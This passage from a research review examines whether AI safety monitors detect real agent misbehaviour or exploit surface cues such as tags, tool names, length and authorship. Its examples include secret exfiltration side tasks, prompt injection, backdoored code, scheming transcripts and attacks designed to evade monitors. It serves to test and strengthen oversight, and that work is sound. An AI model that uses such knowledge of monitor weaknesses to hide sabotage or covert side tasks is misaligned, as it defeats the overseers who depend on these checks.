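Yang and colleagues report how often 22 models miss misbehaviour and raise false alarms, but they don't report a surface baseline. One of their experiments suggests they need one. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on secure and insecure code. On new cases of the same kind, its miss rate fell from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms. But it missed 86% of cases of specification gaming in code. The model may have learned real signs of insecure code that don't occur in gaming, or some other difference between the secure and insecure halves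 of the dataset. A word-count classifier trained on the same data would help tell these explanations apart.

### From a flawed pair to a sound one

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a monitor notices when an agent sends a confidential report to somebody who shouldn't have it.

She creates the positive example by telling one model to prepare a sales report and, as a secret side task, to email it to an outside address. Her negative example is an old log in which another model summarised a document. The two transcripts differ in model, task, tools, prompt and length. Flagging every transcript that contains a "send email" command would separate such pairs perfectly.

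She first gives one model the same sales-report task, files and tools in both cases, which removes the differences in topic and author. But the honest agent sends no email, so the email command and the extra steps still distinguish the positive example. She therefore changes the task so that every agent has to email the report to the finance department. Both agents now send one email, and the recipient distinguishes them.

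The prompts still differ, because one asks for a leak. So she has the agent do the ordinary task once, with no harmful instruction, and pauses it just before the email command. She makes two copies of the transcript. A program completes the command with the approved address in one copy and an unapproved address in the other. Both transcripts end when the mail tool reports success, so they have the same history and almost the same length.

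A monitor could still tell the addresses apart by domain if the approved one always belonged to the company and the unapproved one were always at an outside domain. To prevent this, she uses two company addresses and flips a coin for each task to decide which is current and which is retired. A notice in the task files names both and states that reports must go only to the current one. The notice always has the same form so that its other wording doesn't give the answer away.

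Each transcript now contains both addresses in the notice and one of them again in the command. Across many tasks, the coin flip makes each address the repeated one equally often among the positives and the negatives, so counts of single words carry no information about the label. Unlike with Xu's identical classes, a monitor can still get every case right by comparing the command with the notice.

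She decides which tasks to use before she sees any monitor's score, checks that both emails were really sent, and drops both transcripts if either email was not. Then she runs the word-count classifier and a length baseline anyway, in case the program that filled in the addresses left something behind, such as an extra space.

The finished pair is much narrower than the original idea. It contains no plan, no concealment and no reasoning that leads to the leak, and an honest agent could send a report to a retired address by mistake. A good score would show that the monitor can detect an unauthorised recipient, but not that it can detect an agent that wants to leak something.

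### Tight matching against realism

The best argument for tight matching is that a score on unmatched data can have too many explanations. Pramod and colleagues' two monitors had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.95 when the negatives were ordinary harmless tasks, which gave no sign that they worked differently. Only negatives with the same content as the attacks showed that one monitor's scores hardly depended on what the agent did. More realistic attacks would not have shown this if the negatives had still been about other subjects.

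Matching also makes labels easier to defend. Yang and colleagues chose "verifiability over distributional naturalness" when they built their specification-gaming cases. They point out that in a natural failure, it is often unclear whether a model exploited a loophole or was not good enough to do the task.

The best argument for realism is that matching restricts which attacks a test can include. In an exploratory study, Pramod and colleagues let an adversary reword harmful transcripts but not change the harmful actions, and it evaded the monitor on at most 5 of 40 transcripts in any setting. Pramod and colleagues contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, whose attacks were designed from the start to fit their cover. On that benchmark, a Claude Opus 4.6 monitor with a 1% false-positive rate failed to catch 20 of the 40 attacks in any of ten trials. The monitors and thresholds differ, so the freedom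 to choose actions can't explain the whole gap. But an attacker that plans its actions around the monitor seems far more dangerous than one that can only change the wording, and pairs made by small edits mostly exclude the more dangerous kind.

Matched negatives can also mislead about how many false alarms to expect in deployment. The monitor that flagged at most 10% of ordinary tasks flagged 47% of the twins that refused at the first harmful act. If 1% of a company's harmless traffic looked like those twins, the overall false-positive rate would rise only from 10% to about 10.4%. False alarms on a common kind of harmless traffic that the matched set leaves out could raise the rate much more.

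Each argument is right about a different claim. A developer needs matched pairs to claim that a monitor detects a kind of misbehaviour, because realistic test data can't rule out that the monitor relies on a shortcut. The developer needs attacks that an adversary was free to design, and negatives from ordinary traffic, to claim that the monitor will catch a given share of attacks at a tolerable false-alarm rate. One test set is unlikely to support both claims well. A developer can instead set the threshold on ordinary traffic, as Pramod and colleagues do with their harmless tasks, and report results at that threshold separately for the matched pairs and the realistic attacks.

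## Testing whether a monitor uses the clue

A high floor shows that a monitor could have earned its score through a shortcut. Determining whether a particular monitor did so requires evidence about its decisions.

### Three claims about a cue

Demirkiran and Ernstberger separate three claims:

1. The cue predicts the label.
2. The monitor's decisions correlate with the cue.
3. The monitor's decision changes when only the cue changes.

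A surface baseline can establish the first claim. For the second, let g(x) be 1 if the monitor flags case x and 0 if it doesn't, and let a(z) be 1 if the cue is present. Within a group of cases C, the association is

Δ_assoc(C) = E[g(x) | a(z) = 1, x ∈ C] − E[g(x) | a(z) = 0, x ∈ C]

This is the share flagged among cases with the cue minus the share flagged among cases without it.

The third claim needs edited copies. An edit T turns each case x = (s, z) into T(x) = (s, z′), which has a different cue and is otherwise the same. If the monitor always gives the same answer to the same input, researchers can count how often the edit flips its decision:

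p_flip(T) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[g(xᵢ) ≠ g(T(xᵢ))]

Many language-model monitors are less consistent than that. For them, the quantity of interest is the average change in the probability of a flag, which researchers estimate by calling the monitor several times on each version:

Δ_T = (1/n) Σᵢ { P[g(T(xᵢ)) = 1] − P[g(xᵢ) = 1] }

The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because the monitor's input may not include the cue. For example, a monitor that is given only the problem statement and the program doesn't receive the number of tests. A monitor may also receive a cue and not use it.

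A correlation also doesn't show that the monitor uses the cue, because any accurate monitor's decisions will correlate with a cue that predicts the label. All the unsafe steps in AgentDojo-Traj have the INFORMATION tag in their history. A perfect monitor that did not use the tag would still flag 352 of the 673 tagged steps and none of the untagged ones, an association of 52 percentage points. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore compute the association among the safe steps alone, where it would be zero for a perfect monitor.

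Safe steps with the tag also have an attacker's planted instruction in their history, which other safe steps lack. A monitor that reacts to the instruction would react just as much if the tag had another name. To find out whether a monitor reacts to the tag or the instruction, researchers have to change the tag and leave the instruction unchanged.

### Sixty-four steps in five versions

Demirkiran and Ernstberger first measured the association for seven monitors. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 74.5% of the safe steps that had the tag and 0.4% of those that didn't, a gap of 74.1 points. GPT-5.6 Luna had a gap of 10.5 points, and the other five monitors had gaps between 3.6 and 5.6. They chose Haiku for the experiment because its gap was the largest.

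They then selected 64 steps with the tag, eight safe and eight unsafe from each of the dataset's four domains. A fixed rule made the selection before any monitor had judged an edited step, so the researchers could not favour examples with striking results. Each step has five versions:

- the original
- a rewritten tag, with UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT in place of INFORMATION and the same text inside it
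- aliased tools, with an opaque code in place of the tool's name wherever it occurs, but the same description and arguments
- both changes together
- a placebo, with different spacing in the file format around the step and no change to any word

Haiku judged every version of every step three times, for a total of 960 calls. The table shows how the share of blocked steps changed. The right-hand column, calculated from the published accuracies and effects, covers only the safe steps.

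| Version | Change in share blocked, in points (95% interval) | Safe steps blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 53.1% |
| Rewritten tag | −8.33 (−15.05 to −2.49) | 36.5% |
| Aliased tools | +11.46 (2.69 to 20.59) | 76.0% |
| Both changes | −2.60 (−8.99 to 2.99) | 47.9% |
| Placebo | −1.56 (−6.78 to 2.78) | 50.0% |

Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so the edits changed only how many false alarms it raised. Its accuracy was 73.4% on the originals, 81.8% with the rewritten tag and 62.0% with aliased tools. Two benchmark builders who recorded the same actions under different names could therefore report accuracies about 20 percentage points apart for the same monitor.

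Rewriting the tag lowered blocking of safe steps by 17 points, and only six of the 32 safe steps contributed to the change, so the tag's spelling does not explain most of the 74-point association. Much of the association probably comes from the planted instruction itself. Under this experiment's scoring rule, a step counts as blocked only if the monitor reports a malicious user request or an attack by a third party. Haiku apparently detected the attack in the history and often blocked the agent even though it was not following the planted instruction.

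Demirkiran and Ernstberger repeated the whole procedure with Luna. Rewriting the tag changed blocking by 0.00 points (−3.13 to 3.17), and aliasing the tools changed it by +1.04 (−2.08 to 4.41). Luna also blocked every unsafe step, so the interval for the tag doubles to about ±6 points when only safe steps are counted. That still excludes an effect as large as Luna's 10.5-point association with the tag. Luna's blocking was therefore correlated with the tag but almost insensitive to how the tag was spelled.

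They also tested a compressed copy of TS-Guard, the model trained to judge tool calls, which always gives the same answer to the same input. Rewriting the tag flipped 3 of its 64 decisions, and aliasing the tools flipped 3 of the 63 it completed. Other monitors therefore can't be assumed to share the sensitivity that Haiku showed under this prompt, and they need their own tests.

### Repeated calls, interleaving and the placebo

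Counting flips is misleading when a monitor's answers vary between calls on the same input. If the monitor flags a step with probability q in both the original and edited versions, one call on each will give different answers with probability 2q(1 − q). With q = 0.5, half of the decisions appear to flip even though the edit has no effect.

Luna's results show this on a smaller scale. One call on the original and one on an edited version disagreed for about 6–7% of steps, as did two calls on the same version. The disagreements went in both directions about equally often, so they cancel out in Δ_T, which keeps the sign of each difference.

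The order of the calls matters too. If a researcher made all the original calls before any of the edited ones, a change in the provider's service between the two sets would look like an effect of the edit. Demirkiran and Ernstberger mixed the five versions together in each round of calls.

A language model may respond to a change in its input even when the change carries no information, and editing the tag changes the wording as well as the cue. The placebo measures how much an uninformative change shifts the monitor's decisions, which was −1.56 points. After subtracting this, the effect is −6.77 points for the rewritten tag (−12.82 to −1.61) and +13.02 points for the aliases (4.92 to 21.72), and both intervals still exclude zero.

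However, changing the spacing is only a mild placebo for edits that replace words. A closer placebo would replace or insert some other word. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used one in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* to test models that developers had trained to resist prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in a model's input). They inserted a word common in attacks, such as "override", into one copy of a harmless prompt, and an ordinary technical term of similar length and the same part of speech into another. The attack words raised refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50%, whereas the ordinary terms did not.

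### Did the edits change the meaning?

A changed decision is evidence of a shortcut only if the right decision stayed the same and the edit removed no relevant evidence. Demirkiran and Ernstberger intended their edits to meet those conditions, but they did not have the edited steps checked by someone who didn't know which version was which.

The new tag labels the enclosed text as external and untrusted, which the old one did not. A monitor might reasonably use that information to separate the attacker's words from the agent's own plans. The aliases remove information, since a name such as "send_email" summarises what a tool does. The tool's description remains, but a random-looking code as a name might seem suspicious. The measured effects therefore show sensitivity to these exact edits, and part of that sensitivity may be legitimate.

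Other edits would help narrow down what the monitor is responding to. Replacing a tool's name with a natural synonym, the same one throughout the dataset, would keep the meaning without the strange code. Deleting the tag but keeping the text inside it would test whether the monitor needs a tag at all. The rewrite can't test this because it puts another tag in the same place. Putting the original tag around harmless outside text would test whether the tag alone raises suspicion. Reviewers who don't know the purpose of the edits could then confirm that the correct decision is the same for the original and edited versions.

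The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the tag inflates Haiku's score. A cue can inflate a score only if it predicts the label and the monitor responds to it in the matching direction. All 64 steps contain the tag, so it could not help Haiku tell the safe ones from the unsafe ones. In this sample, the original spelling only added false alarms and made Haiku look worse. The sample is also not random, and the intervals are not adjusted for the number of comparisons.

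### Evidence that monitors respond to something else

Researchers can apply the class swap to a monitor as well as to a surface baseline. Debsarkar and Nahata did this with their Sonnet 5 monitor, which they prompted but did not train on the dataset. The table compares its AUROCs with those of the word-count classifier on the problems where Sonnet 5 produced a backdoor that worked by the dataset's definition.

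| Honest programs / backdoored programs | Word-count classifier | Sonnet 5 monitor |
|---|---|---|
| People / older models | 0.789 | 0.944 |
| Sonnet 5 / older models | 0.905 | 0.966 |
| People / Sonnet 5 | 0.953 | 0.755 |
| Sonnet 5 / Sonnet 5 | 0.749 | 0.819 |

Replacing the human solutions with Sonnet 5's, while keeping the older models' backdoors, raised the classifier's AUROC by 0.116 and the monitor's by 0.022. The monitor's increase is about the size of the noise from scoring the same programs twice, since the monitor repeated its score for a program only 41–72% of the time.

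The third row is more informative, because a monitor that recognised authors should have done best there. The classifier had its best score on that row, but the monitor had its worst. The contrast is even sharper on the larger set of attempted backdoors, almost none of which worked. When honest code written by humans was compared with Sonnet 5's attempts, the classifier scored 0.981 and the monitor 0.446, slightly below chance. The monitor did not separate these two groups of programs, which had different authors but hardly differed in working sabotage.

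Authorship may still have a small effect. When Sonnet 5 had written the backdoors, replacing the human solutions raised the monitor's AUROC from 0.755 to 0.819. Debsarkar and Nahata suggest that Sonnet 5 may favour its own code. But a Claude Haiku 4.5 monitor, which had written none of these programs, showed a similar rise, from 0.729 to 0.784. Both monitors rated the human solutions as more suspicious on average, so competition code may look unusual to them. Haiku 4.5 may also be familiar with Sonnet 5's style, since both are Claude models.

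In the pairs where Sonnet 5 wrote both programs, the near-zero correlation between the monitor's judgements and the classifier's suggests that the monitor made little use of the cues the classifier used there, such as traces of the prompt. It doesn't show whether the monitor uses authorship as a clue, because both programs in each pair had the same author.

The LinuxArena monitor stayed accurate among runs with commands of similar length, so length cannot be the main source of its score. The monitor may still have used length to some extent.

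TS-Guard scored unsafe steps higher than safe ones with identical tool calls, so tool names alone can't explain the difference. The other six monitors that Demirkiran and Ernstberger examined did the same on average. However, the comparison covers only 69 steps, and the monitors may have used either real evidence of misbehaviour or another artifact in the context.

A small pilot came closer to testing real evidence, using eight pairs to check whether the compressed TS-Guard responds to authorisation. The model scored the unsafe case higher in five of the eight pairs in one format and six in another, and never scored it lower. Eight pairs is very few, and nobody independently checked them. But tests like this are needed alongside editing the cue. A monitor that ignores its input altogether will also ignore the tag, so researchers need to show that it responds when the misbehaviour changes.

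### How training can teach a shortcut

Most of these monitors were only prompted, without being trained for the task. Training on labelled cases gives a model more opportunity to learn artifacts, as it did for the models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned to find injected errors.

StruQ and SecAlign are methods for training a model to resist prompt injection, and the attacks in such training data often come late in the prompt. Li and colleagues tested models before and after this training by putting two harmless exam questions in one prompt and measuring how often the model refused each. On general-knowledge questions, the original Llama 3 model refused the second question 4% of the time. After StruQ training, it refused the second question 90% of the time, but the first only 6%. SecAlign raised the refusal rate for the second question from 4% to 34% on Llama 3 and from 2% to 90% on Mistral.

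These are question-answering models, not monitors, and a second question placed after the first somewhat resembles a planted instruction. Their refusals may therefore reflect a crude notion of injection as well as position. Either way, a test containing only attacks would never have revealed the rule they learned in training, because refusing late text blocks late attacks very well.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result for classifiers that label chatbot responses harmful or harmless. Some were trained on data in which the harmful and harmless responses tended to come from different kinds of language model. Tests using paired insertions with control phrases showed that these classifiers had picked up a cue to the harmless class. Classifiers trained on more varied data were much less sensitive to that cue.

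Prompt optimisation lies between prompting and training. The monitor's weights stay the same, but a search keeps whichever prompt scores best on labelled cases, so information about the labels can enter the prompt. A public tutorial for DSPy, a program that rewrites prompts automatically, applies such a search to the dataset of backdoored programs. According to Debsarkar and Nahata, the tutorial's monitor scores the backdoored program higher in 69–81% of pairs. Their word-count classifier, which was trained on the labels, does so in 89.7%. A search could therefore raise the monitor's score considerably by adding rules about coding style, although nobody has shown that this one did.

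### Monitors tuned on synthetic transcripts

An artifact that a monitor learns from one dataset helps it on another only if both datasets contain the artifact. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) used this fact to study monitors for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with the assigned task. They tuned the monitors on 2,000 synthetic transcripts and tested them on 7,500 transcripts of agents running real code in sandboxes.

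For half of the synthetic transcripts, one model wrote the whole transcript in a single response, including the tool results, then revised it until a second model rated it realistic. For the other half, one model acted as the agent and another simulated its tools. The test transcripts came from five settings in ControlArena, with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as agents. In the positives, the agent had a secret side task, and a program confirmed that the agent had completed it.

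Storf and colleagues scored the monitors by partial AUROC, which counts only false-positive rates up to 20%:

pAUROC = (1/0.2) ∫₀^0.2 TPR(f) df

TPR(f) is the catch rate at a false-positive rate of f. A perfect monitor scores 1 and a random one scores 0.1, which is its average catch rate over that range.

When the best combination of 15 prompts and three models was chosen using only synthetic data, the resulting monitors scored 0.866 and 0.853 on the sandbox transcripts, one score for each kind of synthetic data. Prompts that did better on the synthetic transcripts usually did better in the sandboxes too. Refining a one-line prompt on the synthetic data also raised both scores. So the synthetic transcripts contained some signal that carried over to agents acting in real software.

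Storf and colleagues tried to improve the best of the 15 prompts through careful human rewriting and automatic optimisation. Neither method generally raised the test score, and in some cases it fell. The one significant gain came from human rewriting, on transcripts written by a single model. After inspecting the results, they conclude that the later tuning increasingly exploited artifacts of the synthetic data. Their published example of an automatically optimised prompt contains special rules for content moderation, recruitment and resource allocation, which help little in judging shell commands or cloud configurations. These rules are overfitted to subject matter, though not necessarily to an artifact.

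Artifacts are probably not the whole explanation. Storf and colleagues also tuned a monitor on 1,000 separate ControlArena transcripts, which removes most of the difference between tuning and test data, and it scored only 0.81. The tuning was brief and covered only some of the five settings, so a longer attempt might have done better. They also found that adding an instruction to fix one kind of error changed the monitor's judgement everywhere and caused other kinds of errors.

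Choosing a prompt raised the score of the open model Kimi K2.6 by 0.19, and fine-tuning it on the 2,000 synthetic transcripts gave no significant further gain. Li and colleagues found a worse outcome, but Storf and colleagues chose a very low learning rate. At the highest rate they tried, the model gave nearly all cases one of the two extreme scores it had seen in training, and it ranked new synthetic cases much less accurately. A monitor's score can therefore fall after tuning even if the monitor has not learned any artifact.

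The transfer may partly reflect features other than scheming that the two datasets share. In both, a model misbehaved because it was instructed to. Storf and colleagues read the monitors' explanations for correct flags. Some explanations cited comments in which the agent mentioned making its behaviour "subtle", which could easily echo the instruction. Others cited mismatches between what the agent told the user and what it did, which are evidence of deception.

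The test set also leaves out the most informative negatives, which are runs where the agent was given a side task but ignored it. These runs would have contained traces of the instruction without the misbehaviour. Storf and colleagues could not tell them from failed attempts, so they excluded all the runs that failed the completion check, about 49% of those with a side task.

Length is another possible shared cue. In Debsarkar and Nahata's ControlArena data, character count was informative in every setting except the command-line one. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.977 in that setting before any tuning. The transcripts may not be the same, but if the two collections are similar, length cannot explain that score. Publishing length and word-count baselines with the monitors' scores would settle the question for all five settings.

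### An audit in four steps

A developer who wants to know whether a score depends on artifacts can run the available tests in order of difficulty.

For a surface baseline, the developer measures how well word counts, length and metadata alone predict the test set's labels, and runs a control with shuffled labels. If every baseline is at chance, those cues cannot explain the monitor's score, but others might. If one scores well, the monitor's score is not enough to show that it detects misbehaviour.

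In a **group holdout** test, the developer leaves whole domains, templates or sources out of the training data and refits the baseline, and the monitor too if it is trained. AgentDojo's tool names stopped being predictive under this test, but the text of LinuxArena's commands remained predictive in environments the classifier had not seen. A trained monitor that fails on the held-out groups has learned something specific to the groups it was trained on. One that still succeeds may have learned either to detect misbehaviour or to rely on an artifact that all the groups share.

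In a class swap, the developer replaces the honest cases with ones by another author and scores both the baseline and the monitor again, then does the same with the positives. If the baseline's score changes when only the honest cases are replaced, it depends partly on who wrote them. If the monitor's score changes in the same direction, and by more than it varies when the same cases are rescored, the monitor is responding to something about the honest cases' origin. Changes after swapping the positives are harder to interpret, because the new author's attacks may be easier or harder to detect. Debsarkar and Nahata could interpret theirs because the monitor's and the classifier's scores changed in opposite directions, and because they had checked which attacks were real.

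**Paired edit with a placebo.** The developer measures which cues the monitor's decisions correlate with among the negatives, chooses one, and edits only that cue. The original, edited and placebo versions go to the monitor in mixed order, several times each if its answers vary. The possible results support different conclusions:

| Result of the edit | What the developer can conclude |
|---|---|
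| The decisions change more than under the placebo, and reviewers agree that the edit preserved the evidence | The monitor relies on this cue |
| The decisions change more than under the placebo, but the edit may have altered the meaning | The monitor is sensitive to this edit, for reasons that may be legitimate |
| The edit and the placebo change the decisions equally | The monitor may be sensitive to wording or format in general, with no sign of reliance on this cue |
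| Neither changes the decisions | Any reliance on this cue, in this form, is smaller than the test could detect |

The strength of the last result depends on the number of cases. If a consistent monitor changes none of its 64 decisions, and the cases are a random sample, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 4.6% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

The 960 calls to Haiku cost $3.41 and the calls to Luna cost $0.48, so cost is not a serious obstacle. Most of the work is in designing edits that change a cue without changing what a careful reader would conclude.

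Passing every step shows only that a monitor's score does not depend much on the cues tested. To claim that the monitor detects misbehaviour, the developer also needs to test it with the opposite edit, which changes the misbehaviour and keeps the cues the same, as a well-made matched pair does.
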